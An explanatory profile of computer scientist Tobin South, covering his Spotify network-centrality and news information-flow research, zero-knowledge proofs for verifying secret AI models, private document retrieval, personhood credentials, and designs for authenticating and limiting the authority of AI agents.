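# Tobin South: career and work, from Adelaide to the MIT Media Lab and AI agent identity

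## Early studies and research in Adelaide

Tobin South is an Australian computer scientist who works on how people can check AI systems without exposing private data, and on how AI agents can prove whom they act for. His doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems* (South, 2025), lists two degrees from Adelaide, a bachelor's in mathematics and computer science (2018) and a Master of Philosophy in applied mathematics (2021). He moved to MIT in September 2021 and finished the doctorate in spring 2025. According to his website, he became head of AI agents and MCP at the software company WorkOS in April 2025 and joined the AI developer Anthropic that December. He is also a research fellow at Stanford University.

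Four terms recur in his later work. An AI agent is an AI system that acts on a person's behalf, for example by using software or buying things. Authentication means establishing who or what is making a request. Authorization means deciding what an identified person or program may do. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is an open standard for connecting AI systems to tools and data. Without a common standard, developers have to write and maintain each connection separately, according to Ping Identity's *What is Model Context Protocol (MCP)?*.

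### From electrical engineering to mathematics

South enrolled at the University of Adelaide to study electrical engineering. He said in the university's *International Day of Mathematics Profile* (2020) that the course had enough mathematics for him to fall in love with the subject, and he changed degrees. He graduated as valedictorian and stayed for an MPhil, a research master's degree, under Lewis Mitchell and Matthew Roughan. Both were chief investigators at ACEMS, a national research centre for mathematics and statistics. In the acknowledgements of his MIT thesis, South credited both men above everyone else he listed for teaching him "what it meant to do science and ask the right questions".

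His website also mentions a first startup, which failed. A conference biography, AI Engineer's *Tobin South*, places the startup and some work in Australia's public sector before his move to the United States.

South also contributed to Australia's COVID-19 forecasting. From July 2020, a consortium under contract to the Australian Government produced weekly forecasts of daily case numbers for every state and territory. Moss, Tobin and colleagues (2026) reviewed about 100,000 of those predictions in *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response*. South is one of the 19 authors (the Tobin cited here is Ruarai Tobin). The University of Adelaide's team supplied a branching process model, in which each infected person passes the virus to a random number of others. The consortium combined it with models from up to three other institutions, giving every team equal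 weight, and the combined forecast consistently outperformed the individual models. It performed worst in the first Omicron wave, in early 2022, when it predicted the peaks about two weeks too late.

### Composers, rappers and a jump in the ranking

South's first substantial research project grew out of a student vacation scholarship from the Australian Mathematical Sciences Institute. The project examined the network of musicians on the streaming service Spotify and produced a result about a standard way of ranking the members of any network.

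In December 2017, South began using a program to collect data from Spotify's public data interface. The program started with Kanye West, listed everyone who had performed on any of his tracks, and did the same for each of those artists until no new artists remained in January 2018. *Popularity and Centrality in Spotify Networks* (South, Roughan and Mitchell, 2020) describes the resulting network of 1,250,065 artists and 3,766,631 links, where a link means that one artist appears on another's track. For 918,504 of the artists, South also collected Spotify's popularity score, a whole number from 0 to 100 that depends on how often and how recently people have played the artist's music.

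The three used eigenvector centrality to find the most important artists. By this measure, an artist is important if linked to other important artists. A table A represents the network, with a 1 where two artists are linked and a 0 elsewhere, and a list v holds the artists' scores. Each artist's score must be proportional to the sum of the scores of the artists they are linked to, so Av = λv. The number λ is called an eigenvalue and v its eigenvector. A large network has many such pairs, and the centrality scores come from the pair with the largest λ.

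On the full network Mozart came first and Bach second. South then removed the least popular artists, raising the cut-off a point at a time, as a researcher might who could not afford to collect everyone and started with the famous. Up to a cut-off of 46 the top five were all classical composers. At 47 they were all rappers: Rick Ross, Lil Wayne, T.I., 2 Chainz and French Montana. The composers had not left the network. Mozart, Bach and Tchaikovsky all have popularity scores well above 60, yet between one cut-off and the next they lost almost all their centrality. (South told the university's profile writer that he had once worked out who the most important rapper was, and that it was 2 Chainz. The published rankings put Rick Ross first.)

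A small hypothetical network illustrates how such a sudden change can happen. It contains a hub with 36 neighbours who have no other links, alongside a group of six people who are all linked to one another.

- In the hub's part, λ times a neighbour's score must equal the hub's score, and λ times the hub's score must equal the sum of the 36 neighbours' scores. Put together, these give λ² = 36, so λ = 6.
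- In the group of six everyone has the same score and five neighbours, so λ = 5.

The hub's eigenvalue of 6 is larger than the group's 5, so the hub and its neighbours have all the centrality and the group of six has none, or almost none if one thin link joins the two parts. If the hub's neighbours are removed one by one, the two eigenvalues tie at 5 when 25 neighbours are left. After 12 removals, 24 are left and the hub's eigenvalue is the square root of 24, about 4.9. The centrality then jumps to the group of six, although no member of that group has gained a link and the hub still has almost five times as many links as any of them.

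On Spotify, the composers resemble the hub. Classical artists had 729 links on average, mostly to obscure performers, and the mean popularity of their neighbours was about 20. Rap artists had 94 links on average, to neighbours with a mean popularity of about 42. Raising the cut-off therefore removes the composers' neighbours first. South and colleagues tracked the eigenvalues as the cut-off rose and found that the second-largest approached the largest and overtook it at the jump. They also deleted every artist with a popularity between 40 and 50 and repeated the procedure. The jump still occurred, at a lower cut-off, so a few well-placed artists near the threshold cannot have caused it.

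The three then built an artificial network to see which features the effect requires. It had 10,000 ordinary members and two tightly connected groups: "community leaders", who had many links to unpopular members, and "celebrities", who had fewer links, all to popular members. The same jump appeared, close to the point where the celebrities' average number of links overtook the leaders'. The Spotify data fit this account only partly. Classical and rap artists change places in average number of links, but at some distance from the jump in centrality, and in neither genre are the artists close to all being linked to each other.

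The mathematical result is secure, and it is useful to anyone who ranks the members of a network from a partial sample, because eigenvector centrality has a reputation for coping well with missing data. Researchers can check for this problem by also computing the second eigenvalue. If it is close to the first, a slightly different sample could produce different leaders. PageRank, a related method that adds random jumps around the network, showed the same change of leaders on the Spotify data, but the change was spread over many cut-offs. The result is weaker as a finding about music. Most of Mozart's links come from recordings of his work by people born long after he died, and artists with more releases have more links almost automatically (the correlation between the two, on logarithmic scales, was 0.84).

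South collected and analysed the data and wrote the model, Roughan spotted the jump and gave the eigenvalue explanation, and Mitchell supervised and helped to interpret the results.

### Who copies whom in the news

South's MPhil was mainly about how information moves between news outlets on social media. The university presented it as research on misinformation, but the method he developed is more general because it tracks wording regardless of whether it is true.

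Most earlier work on Twitter had followed hashtags or keywords, which throws away the rest of the text. South, Smart and colleagues (2022), in *Information flow estimation*, used all of it. Take two outlets, a source S and a target T. At each word of T's tweets, a program looks for the longest run of words starting there that S had already posted before that moment. If the runs are long, S's past is a good guide to T's text. The lengths go into a formula for what information theorists call a cross-entropy rate:

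h(T‖S) = (N_T × log₂ N_S) ÷ (Λ₁ + Λ₂ + … )

N_T and N_S are the lengths of the two texts in words, and each Λ is the longest match at one position in T. The result is the number of bits per word that someone would need to write down T's text if they already had S's earlier text, so longer matches lower the result.

The program infers the direction of information flow by comparing each account's text only with the other's earlier text. Suppose outlet A tweets a headline at nine o'clock and outlet B repeats it at ten. The program finds a long match when it compares B's tweet with A's earlier text, but not when it compares A's tweet with B's, because B had not yet posted the headline. Comparing the two rates gives a net flow from A to B. An account also cannot appear influential by copying everyone else, since its copies always come after the originals.

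The raw difference between the rates is a poor way to compare many outlets, because an outlet with a large vocabulary is hard to predict from any outlet's past and has high rates for that reason alone. South and his co-authors tried several corrections. The best divided each rate by the sum of the rates from all the other outlets into the same target, which measures how well S predicts T compared with how well the other outlets do.

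Nobody knows the true flows between real newsrooms, so the team tested the measures on simulated ones. Each simulated outlet either wrote something new or copied a passage from a neighbour's earlier text, with probabilities the researchers set. Across networks of 10 to 40 outlets, the best measure had a correlation of 0.97 with the copying probabilities. The next best, which divides by the target's unpredictability, reached 0.94. The raw difference reached about 0.86, and a comparison of simple word frequencies reached 0.05.

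In the same simulations, the best measure got the direction of a link right only about 65% of the time, which is less impressive than those correlations. Both results can be true if most of the errors were on weak links, and the team found that performance dropped sharply when copying became rare. Large flows are much more reliable than small ones, and an average over many links is much more reliable than any single link.

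For the real data, South collected every tweet of 2019 from outlets on the media-rating site AllSides that had more than 50,000 followers and posted more than ten times a day on average. This gave 2,846,284 tweets from 123 outlets. The two largest flows ran from the *Wall Street Journal* to its own opinion account and from one paper in the USA Today network to a sister paper, and served more as a check on the method than as a discovery. Several large American organisations ranked near the top by average outgoing flow, including *USA Today*, the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*, but the top ten also included *Deseret News*, a small Utah organisation.

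Across all 123 outlets, South and colleagues found no significant correlation between an outlet's average outgoing flow and its number of followers or tweets. Outlets that AllSides rates as right or leaning right had about 13 million followers in total, compared with 149 million for those in the centre, but still contributed a large amount of text that others later matched. "Influence" here means being early with wording that later appears elsewhere. It does not measure whether an outlet reaches or persuades readers, and follower counts may still matter a great deal for both.

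Being early also does not establish causation. If two outlets work from the same press release, the one that tweets first will look like the other's source even if neither has read the other. The team encountered this problem when they applied the measure to full articles about the Christchurch mosque shootings. Much of the new information came from the New Zealand government, whose statements were not in the data, and no outlet stood out as the origin. The time of a tweet also only approximates the time of publication, so a newsroom that breaks a story on its website and tweets it an hour later may not be identified as the source.

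A third dataset, of about 3 million tweets from the Internet Research Agency, the Russian "troll factory" active around the 2016 American election, raises the same difficulty more sharply. Text flowed mainly from accounts posing as right-wing Americans, particularly to accounts posing as left-wing ones, and the authors took this as a hint of deliberate strategy. They may be right, but one organisation ran all the accounts, and staff working from shared instructions could produce the same pattern without any account responding to another. To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher would need the instructions themselves or an outside event that silenced only one group of accounts.

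South contributed the most to this study. He conceived it with Mitchell, wrote the software, assembled the data and drafted the paper. Bridget Smart worked on validation and the figures, and Mitchell and Roughan supervised. South was at MIT by the time the paper appeared.

### The Living Lab and the move to MIT

South came to MIT through the bigdata Living Lab, which MIT set up in 2019 at Lot Fourteen, an innovation district in Adelaide. The lab was established under an agreement with the state government, with backing from the bank BankSA, the telecoms company Optus and the data firm DSpark. It gave local researchers access to data they could not easily have got elsewhere. According to the Government of South Australia, South used his time there to study how the diversity of workers' skills contributes to an economy's resilience and potential for job growth. This was a new subject for him,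 but like his music and news studies, the work measured a large social system using records that people leave behind.

In comments to ACEMS, South credited Mitchell with setting up the collaborations that led to MIT and with leaving him free to follow varied interests. In his thesis, he also thanked Morgan Frank, a labour market researcher, for a lunch in Adelaide and for support that "unlocked everything that came after".

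In June 2021 the university announced that he had won a Fulbright Future Scholarship, which allows Australian students to take a full doctorate in the United States. He joined the MIT Media Lab that September, aged 23, for what Cameron, in *Future bright*, described as a five-year placement under Alex "Sandy" Pentland, whose Human Dynamics group uses large datasets to study how people behave together. He planned to continue the kind of work he had done in Adelaide. The University of Adelaide's *Fulbright recipients set to expand research horizons* described his subject as new tools for analysing complex systems, and listed information warfare, economic analysis and human mobility as applications, but not AI.

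## Doctoral research at MIT on private and verifiable AI

South went to MIT to study social systems, and an early project there stayed close to that plan. In *Building a healthier feed* (2022), South, Lothian and colleagues proposed ranking posts in a social media feed by how often the reader and the author visit the same places, so that people see more from those they are likely to meet.

The team had two phones compute the overlap between their location histories, though it would have been easier to build such a feed by giving everyone's history to a company. Each phone converts its GPS records into short codes for areas on a map. Alice's phone encrypts her codes and sends them to Bob's. Bob's phone encrypts his codes and sends them to Alice's, which encrypts them a second time, shuffles them and returns them. Because the order of the two encryptions makes no difference, Bob's phone can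 remove its own layer and count how many of his codes match Alice's, but the shuffling hides which ones.

In data from 130 residents of a housing community, this overlap explained the strength of existing friendships better than Bluetooth records of who had been near whom. The count can still leak information because Bob chooses his own list. He can submit a single address and learn whether Alice has been there, unless her phone rejects short lists.

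In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, South began applying the same kind of cryptography to language models. According to his website, he interned that summer with the Cryptography and Plurality teams at Microsoft Research, and in December won an MIT grant to study end-to-end privacy for generative AI.

Pentland supervised the doctorate, and Robert Mahari co-authored most of the projects in it. Thomas Hardjono worked with South on AI agents, and Shayne Longpre brought him into large studies of training data. The other committee members were Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research and Michiel Bakker, who holds posts at MIT and Google DeepMind.

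### Three aims that can conflict

The thesis uses three main terms:

- **Privacy** means that a system does not leak sensitive information to a potential attacker. The information may be training data, users' questions or the model weights, the learned numbers that determine how an AI model behaves.
- **Verifiability** is the ability to confirm that a claim about a system is true, often by technical means.
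- **Auditability** is the ability to find out how people have used a system, check that it behaves as expected and trace the cause when it does harm.

Privacy often conflicts with the other two. A company that publishes its weights lets outsiders test the model but gives away valuable property. If it keeps them secret, the public has to trust its test results. South argues that careful technical design can serve all three aims, because cryptography lets a company prove a statement about secret data without revealing anything else.

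This works for claims that someone can write as a computation, such as a test score. It helps an investigator less when they don't yet know what to look for, because someone has to choose a statement before proving it. The thesis also mainly presents separate components. Its last chapter combines them in worked examples and a short story about an office in Boston, but South did not build and measure the whole system.

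### Proving a benchmark score

The most developed component is a method for proving how well a secret model performs. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) were concerned that a provider might invent a score, or test one model and then serve another. They compared this switch to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. A company could tune a model for safety, report the results, and then give customers an untuned version that performs better.

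A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret data behind it. A zkSNARK is a short proof of this kind that anyone can check quickly without any exchange with the prover. To make one, software first breaks a calculation into small equations. A neural network, for example, constantly multiplies two lists of numbers pair by pair and adds up the results. The software keeps a running total m and requires at each step that

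mᵢ₊₁ = mᵢ + xᵢyᵢ

The prover encodes all the values as polynomials. If even one equation fails, the polynomials disagree at almost every point, so checking a random point will almost certainly reveal the error. The verifier does not have to repeat the calculation or see the weights.

The method has five steps:

1. **Fix the model.** The provider publishes a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes. A toolkit called ezkl converts the model into equations and produces two keys, a large one for making proofs and a small one for checking them.
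2. **Run the benchmark.** The provider runs the model on the test questions in the ordinary way and records each input and output.
3. **Prove each output.** Each proof shows that a model with the published hash turns this input into this output.
4. **Combine the proofs.** The provider can simply bundle them, which reveals every output. It can also make a further proof that reveals only the final score, at extra cost.
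5. **Answer challenges.** A customer who later doubts an output can demand a proof for it. If the hash in the new proof matches the one in the benchmark proofs, the model with the published score can produce that output.

Under South and colleagues' "predict, then prove" approach, the provider returns the answer at once and keeps a small record of the input, the output and the hash. It can make the proof minutes or days later, or only if someone asks, so customers don't have to wait for it.

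Random challenges can catch a provider that cheats only occasionally. Suppose it uses a cheaper model for 5% of requests, and that model's outputs always differ from the promised model's. Fifty random challenges would have about a 92% chance of catching it (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The real figure would be lower, because a cheaper model often gives the same answer. South and colleagues acknowledge that a proof shows only that the promised model *can* produce the output, not that the provider used it at the time.

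They also suggest a reward of c/p for users who catch the provider cheating, where c is the cost of a proof and p is the probability of an audit. That formula looks wrong, since the break-even reward depends on how often audits catch cheating. If an audit would reveal cheating on a fraction q of requests, the user breaks even with a reward of c/q.

### What the proofs cost

The team tested the method on small models, using ordinary processors without graphics chips.

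| Model | Weights | Time to prove one output | Time to verify | Proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple digit classifier | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 0.02 s | 14 MB |
| Small image network | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 390 MB |
| Image generator (decoder only) | 1,065,000 | 142 s | 0.42 s | 16 GB |
| Small language model (nanoGPT) | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 219 GB |

The small image network was practical to evaluate. MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 10,000 test images, so proving the network's outputs for all of them one after another would take about 8.6 hours.

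The language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token needs its own proof. Proving 100 tokens one after another would take 278,100 seconds, or about 77 hours. The provider can instead generate the whole text first and then prove the tokens in parallel, but every machine then needs enough memory for the 219 GB key.

The paper describes proving time as roughly proportional to the number of equations, which fits the smaller models. However, the language model had 4.7 times as many equations as the image generator and took nearly 20 times as long. The software rounds the number of equations up to a power of two, which explains only part of the difference.

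The method has limits besides speed. A proof cannot make a poor benchmark informative, and a provider could train a model to do well on the test and then serve that same model. Each challenge covers only one output. The proofs reveal the model's general type, and they apply to a version with rounded numbers, whose outputs can differ from the original's by a few percent.

In a later project with Carl-Leander Henneking, South tried to save time by proving only part of a model. Many companies start from a public model and add a small private correction, so that a layer computes Wx + BAx, where W is public and B and A are secret. Anyone can recompute Wx, so only BAx needs a proof. South warns that outsiders might reconstruct the secret part from enough inputs and outputs, which is a serious problem for the scheme. Because the correction is linear, outsiders who can see both x and BAx can solve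 for BA, apart from rounding, once they have as many independent inputs as x has entries. For a model that uses lists of 4,096 numbers, a few thousand tokens of text could be enough.

### Proof systems in 2025 and 2026

South's timings are now out of date. By 2025, a similar time was enough for a model with 28,000 times as many weights as South's language model. *DiFR* (2025) gives about 2,646 seconds per token for a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, proved with a newer compiler, ZKTorch. Part of the gain came from replacing ezkl, which was flexible but slow. *ZKTorch* (2025) reports that ezkl needed 966 seconds for a language model with a million weights, while a rival toolkit needed 159 seconds per token for one with 117 million.

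*DiFR* still judged zero-knowledge proofs impractical for production. A year later, in *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a run of 4,096 tokens through a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. That is about 0.023 seconds per token, compared with South's 2,781 seconds for a model roughly 130,000 times smaller. The proof took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and cost about 6.4 cents at public prices.

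Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so it does not do everything South wanted. A company that used Sable with secret weights would leak them after about 20,000 proofs, so the system suits models whose weights are already public. The model also has to run in whole-number arithmetic, and its first choice of next token then matches the original model's only 86.3% of the time.

FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that Solberg describes, hides the model's weights. It handles a model that has about 400 billion weights and uses about 16 billion of them for each token, and it processes about 111 tokens per second on one graphics processor. By default, though, each proof checks only the token that follows a 1,024-token passage. The system also does not check random sampling, which chatbots commonly use to vary their answers.

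Other published systems are slower. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) found proving times of about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token, and slowdowns of 10 to 1,000 times where researchers had reported a baseline. Proofs are therefore still too slow to attach to every chatbot reply, but a regulator could now use them to spot-check a large model.

### Searching documents in private

While benchmark proofs protect a model's owner, South's work on document search aimed to protect the people who use a model and those whose records it reads. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's prompt. South and Mahari argued in May 2023 that this makes AI systems easier to audit. An operator can list the records the model received for an answer, although the list does not show how the model used them.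 The operator can also correct or delete a record without retraining the model. However, whoever runs the database can see both the questions and the documents.

The first of the thesis's two solutions is secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a result together without showing one another their inputs. In *Don't forget private retrieval* (2023), Guy Zyskind, South and Pentland split both the question and the database among several servers. Zyskind and South contributed equally to the paper.

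To hide the number 5 by splitting it among three servers, its owner picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line 5 + 3x. The servers receive the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14 respectively. One server's point doesn't reveal the number, because a line through it could have any height at x = 0. Any two servers can reconstruct the line and find the 5. The servers can also add hidden numbers by adding their shares, and can multiply them if they exchange some messages.

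Search software represents each question and document as a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The servers multiply and add the hidden lists to score every document, find the highest score without seeing it, and repeat until they have as many documents as the user wants. They then extract each document using a hidden list with a 1 in that document's position and 0 everywhere else, so no server learns which documents it has returned.

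The exact search found the best match 97.5% of the time and took up to 10 seconds to return the top result or the top five from 100,000 items. All the "servers" in this test were processes on one machine, so a real deployment would also have network delays.

To speed up larger searches, Zyskind and colleagues group the documents into clusters and compare the question only with documents in the nearest few. With 100,000 documents, that might mean about 316 clusters of 316 documents each. The servers exchange much less data, but they must still process the whole index, because skipping a cluster would reveal that it was irrelevant. A faster version skips clusters, but this reveals to the servers roughly what the question is about.

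Users have to trust that fewer than half of the servers are corrupt, and that all of them follow the protocol. A trusted party must also supply random numbers in advance. These are strong assumptions if one company runs all the servers, but they are more plausible if, say, several hospitals run one each.

The second solution is a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that shields data in use and can attest which code it runs. In a 2023 design that South also developed with Zyskind, members of a community encrypt their records so that only the environment can read them. A user's device checks the attestation and sends an encrypted question. The environment decrypts the question, searches the records and passes the relevant ones to the language model.

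The project stalled because graphics processors, which large language models need, did not support protected environments. NVIDIA's H100 chip later added this support, and South updated the design for his thesis. He says the chip runs nearly as fast as unprotected hardware, but gives no measurements for the search system.

This approach requires trust in the chip maker and in the service that confirms the attestation. Attackers have broken such environments before, and Zyskind and colleagues gave this as their reason for choosing multi-party computation. NVIDIA's guarantee for the newer H100 excludes "sophisticated physical attacks", according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. This gap is important when the user wants protection from a cloud company, because the company has physical access to the machine. The same article describes a June 2025 design by Anthropic and Pattern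 Labs in which a server receives its keys only after every stage of its start-up passes a check. The two companies called it an early sketch.

Protected hardware is still more practical for most organisations because it can run the language model as well as the search. Multi-party computation is worth the overhead when nobody will rely on a single chip maker and there are several independent organisations that can run the servers.

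### Large joint projects

South was the lead author of the zkSNARK paper and of a later paper, included in his thesis, on how AI agents can prove whom they act for. He had a smaller or more specific role in several larger projects.

The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence on AI safety for policymakers. South led its two sections on privacy, one on risks and one on methods. The first covers three groups of risks: a model may memorise and repeat personal details from its training data, a system may leak information that people give it during use, and criminals may use AI to find or infer private facts about someone. South's own research deals mostly with leaks during use, which he considered less explored from a technical security perspective.

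He contributed to the Data Provenance Initiative, which Longpre and Mahari led. The initiative examines where AI training data comes from and what its owners allow. Its best-known study, *Consent in Crisis* (2024), found what the MIT Media Lab called "a dramatic drop" in the content available to the collections that developers use to build AI.

South's cryptographic work includes zkTax, a project he helped develop with Alex Berke and others. In zkTax, a tax authority signs a person's return, and the person can then prove one fact from it, such as an income above some threshold, while hiding the rest. South's thesis proposes the same approach for training data, so that a developer could prove, for example, that less than 10% of a collection is under copyright without publishing the collection. The proof would depend on the accuracy of a signed list of the data. If the developer signs its own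 list and leaves out copyrighted files, the proof will not reveal the omission.

He also co-wrote *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a paper with more than 30 authors, led by Anka Reuel and Ben Bucknall. It surveys the technical work that governments and others would need in order to oversee AI, including ways to check developers' claims about their models, data and computing power.

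## His proposals for identifying and authorizing AI agents

In August 2024, South and 31 co-authors proposed a way for people to show a website that they are human without revealing who they are. Steven Adler and Zoë Hitzig of OpenAI and Shrey Jain of Microsoft led the work, and South was one of its 15 named main contributors. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) argued that AI was making it cheap to create fake people online. Programs could already solve the puzzles websites use to keep out bots and fake the photos required by some identity checks.

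A personhood credential is a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person without revealing who they are. The idea relied on the fact that AI systems in 2024 could neither pass as a person offline nor break modern cryptography.

### How a personhood credential works

To enrol, a person gives an issuer evidence tied to the physical world, such as a passport or a tax number. The issuer checks that it has not already given this person a credential and then issues one. Credentials expire or need regular renewal, which limits the use of stolen or sold ones.

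To use the credential, the person's phone sends a website a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a valid one, along with a pseudonym for that website. Adler and colleagues do not commit to one design, but a common approach is for the phone to keep a secret number s, which the issuer signs without seeing it. The phone then computes

pseudonym = H(s, name of the website)

where H is a function that nobody can feasibly run backwards, and proves that the issuer signed the s inside it. If someone signs up twice to the same forum, the same pseudonym comes out and the forum can refuse the second account. A dating site receives a pseudonym that looks unrelated. Even if the forum, the dating site and the issuer pool their data, none of them has s, so they cannot link the two accounts through the credential. They may still be able to link them in other ways, for example through the person's browser or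 email address.

Each issuer gives a person only one credential, but there can be several issuers. If a forum accepts credentials from five issuers, one person can open five accounts. This is a deliberate compromise, because a single issuer would stop more fake accounts but would have too much power.

One objection is that credentials could exclude people. About 850 million people have no official identification, and refugees may struggle to obtain or keep a credential. Adler and colleagues reply that issuers can accept other kinds of evidence and offer ways to recover a lost credential. Websites, they say, can also ask for a credential only for extra features. They add that credentials might help some of the 3.3 billion people who have no official digital identity for online transactions.

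Another objection is that the credentials could give governments, issuers and websites too much power. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, and an issuer could decide which websites may use its credentials. A user suspended by a website by mistake could no longer return under a new name. In response, the paper proposes having several issuers, keeping as little data as possible, and adding outside audits and democratic oversight.

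These replies describe what a good system would need, but the authors did not test whether a real one would meet those requirements. Competition between issuers is also a weak safeguard if websites can choose which issuers to accept, because most sites might accept only the government's credential and leave users no real choice.

Adler and colleagues also suggested using the credentials for AI agents. An agent on an anonymous marketplace could prove that a real person is behind it, and the marketplace could suspend that person if the agent cheated. But the marketplace would not learn what the person had allowed the agent to do, or who the person is, which a cheated customer would need to know in order to sue. Adler and colleagues expected agents to need a fuller framework.

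### Authenticated delegation

South led an attempt to provide one. In January 2025, South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, set out a design for authenticated delegation, which means giving an agent limited authority in a form that others can verify, including who gave it. A third party should be able to verify:

- that it is dealing with an AI agent
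- which user the agent acts for
- what the user has allowed the agent to do.

Suppose Ana wants an agent to book her a return flight from Adelaide to Sydney for no more than $400. She could paste her card number into the prompt and tell the agent to stay within budget. The limit would hold only if the model followed that instruction, and the airline would not know about it.

OAuth 2.0 already solves part of this problem. It is a widely used standard that lets a user give one program limited access to another service. If Ana connects a calendar app to her airline account, she logs in with the airline and agrees to let the app read her bookings. The app receives a token, a piece of data it sends with each request. It never receives her password, and the token does not let it buy anything. OpenID Connect, a layer on OAuth 2.0, lets a service identify the user. A provider such as Google checks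 Ana's login and issues a signed ID token with information about her.

South and colleagues keep the ID token and add two more. Ana logs in to her provider, registers the agent there and issues a delegation token. (The company that supplies the agent could register it automatically.) The agent then has three credentials to present:

| Credential | Issued by | What it states for Ana's flight |
|---|---|---|
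| User's ID token | Ana's provider | The user is Ana |
| Agent-ID token | Ana's provider | This is an AI agent, with this identifier and these capabilities |
| Delegation token | Ana | The agent may buy one return flight from Adelaide to Sydney for up to $400, before Friday |

The delegation token also refers to the other two, for example by including their hashes, so nobody can attach it to a different user or agent.

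When the agent tries to buy a ticket, the airline checks the signatures and confirms that the three tokens belong together. It also checks that the delegation has not expired and that Ana has not withdrawn it, then compares the purchase with the limits. If the fare is $380, the airline charges the card stored in Ana's account and logs the sale under both Ana and the agent. If the fare is $460, the airline's software refuses the sale, however the agent words its request. The agent can look for a cheaper flight or ask Ana for a new permission.

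The airline should also check that the agent is the token's rightful holder. The digital identity consultant Heather Flanagan (2026) explains in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that many OAuth tokens work like cash, so a thief who copies one can use it. A safer token works only for software that can prove it holds a matching secret key.

An agent can exceed the spending limit by buying from more than one seller. If it buys a $380 ticket from each of two airlines, both sales pass because neither airline knows about the other sale. Someone who sees both payments, such as the card company, would have to enforce the total. South and colleagues acknowledge more generally that some limits only work if an outside party enforces them reliably.

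### Turning instructions into permissions

Most users will not write permissions in code. South and colleagues therefore suggest that the user writes an instruction in ordinary language, a language model translates it into structured rules, and the user reviews and approves them. Ordinary software then enforces the rules. Ana might write "get me to Sydney and back next week for under $400, and leave my points alone", which could become:

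- **Purchase:** one return fare, Adelaide to Sydney, next week
- **Maximum price:** $400, including taxes and baggage
- **Frequent-flyer points:** no access
- **Expires:** Friday

If the model leaves out the words "including taxes and baggage", the agent can buy a $390 fare that costs Ana $460 once she checks in a suitcase. She has to notice the omission when she reviews the rules. The team did not measure how accurately models make these translations. This is the most important gap in the proposal, because the software will enforce a rule even if it is wrong.

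The authors recommend relying mainly on rules about resources, such as accounts, files and payment methods, because software can check these exactly. It is much harder to write an enforceable rule for a task such as "choose the most convenient flight". For unusual or risky actions, the agent can stop and ask the user. Too many requests would make the system less safe, since people start approving them without reading them.

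Ana's agent might also pass the purchase to a second agent that specialises in bookings. In the January 2025 design, the booking agent replies with its own structured interpretation of the permissions, and either Ana or the first agent approves it. If the reply says "$400 each way", the approver sees the mistake before anyone spends money. The two agents also check each other's credentials. But the airline still needs proof that the booking agent's authority came from Ana and does not exceed what she granted.

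### The OpenID Foundation white paper

South returned to this problem in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect. He began the work in April 2025 and was its lead editor, with 20 co-authors. The paper came out that October.

Its main recommendation is to replace impersonation with delegation. If Ana's agent logs in with her password, the airline's records show that Ana bought the ticket. If the ticket is wrong, the records don't show whether she or the agent made the mistake. With delegation, the agent's token names both of them, typically with Ana in a field called "sub" (subject) and the agent in one called "act" (actor). In the January design, Ana signed the delegation herself, so she would have needed her own signing key. An ordinary OAuth server can instead issue the token naming both of them once she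 consents, which should be easier to deploy.

South and his co-authors concluded that existing standards work well when one organisation controls everything and the user is present. If Ana's employer ran both the agent and the booking tool, its IT department could set the spending limit, log both identities and remove the agent's account when it was no longer needed. Another standard, Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), lets an agent send an approval request to Ana's phone and do other work while it waits.

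Chains of agents that cross organisations are harder to manage. Permissions should shrink at each step. For example, Ana's agent might pass on authority to spend up to $390 with one airline. The white paper describes two ways to do this. In the first, the agent asks a central server for a token with narrower permissions. This makes permissions easier to cancel, but every hand-over has to wait for the server.

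The other way uses tokens that an agent can narrow by itself. In one type, called a macaroon, the agent adds a restriction and computes

new signature = HMAC(old signature, "one airline, up to $390")

where HMAC is a keyed hash, with the old signature as the key. The agent passes on the new signature and keeps the old one. The booking agent can add further restrictions in the same way, but it cannot remove any, because it cannot work backwards to the old signature. Whoever issued the original token can repeat the calculation to check the result.

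The disadvantage is that the booking agent's token may keep working after Ana changes her mind and cancels the first agent's access, because nobody has to contact the server before using the token. South and his co-authors call this problem largely unsolved. They suggest that services alert one another when a user withdraws permission, and that tokens allow only a fixed number of uses. A single-use token would limit Ana's loss to one $390 ticket.

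Some agents bypass these controls. An agent that clicks through the airline's website in Ana's browser looks like Ana and may never present a token. Under a proposal called Web Bot Auth, the agent's platform would sign the agent's web requests. The airline would then know which platform the agent came from, but not what Ana had allowed.

Agents that serve a group are another unsolved problem. If a chief financial officer's agent answers questions in a shared chat channel, it could reveal salaries that only the officer is allowed to see. OAuth was designed for a program acting for one person, and no widely used protocol limits an agent to what everyone in the channel is allowed to see.

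### What standards bodies had adopted by late 2026

The white paper did not set any standards. The OpenID Foundation's *Let's Discuss Identity Management in AI* explains that community groups like the one that produced the white paper do not write specifications, but refer gaps to groups that do.

The white paper's clearest influence was on advice to the US government. In March 2026 the OpenID Foundation answered a request for information about agent security from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to the foundation's *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* (2026), the response developed the white paper's analysis into concrete recommendations. The foundation asked NIST to direct organisations towards emerging standards and to avoid prescriptive rules.

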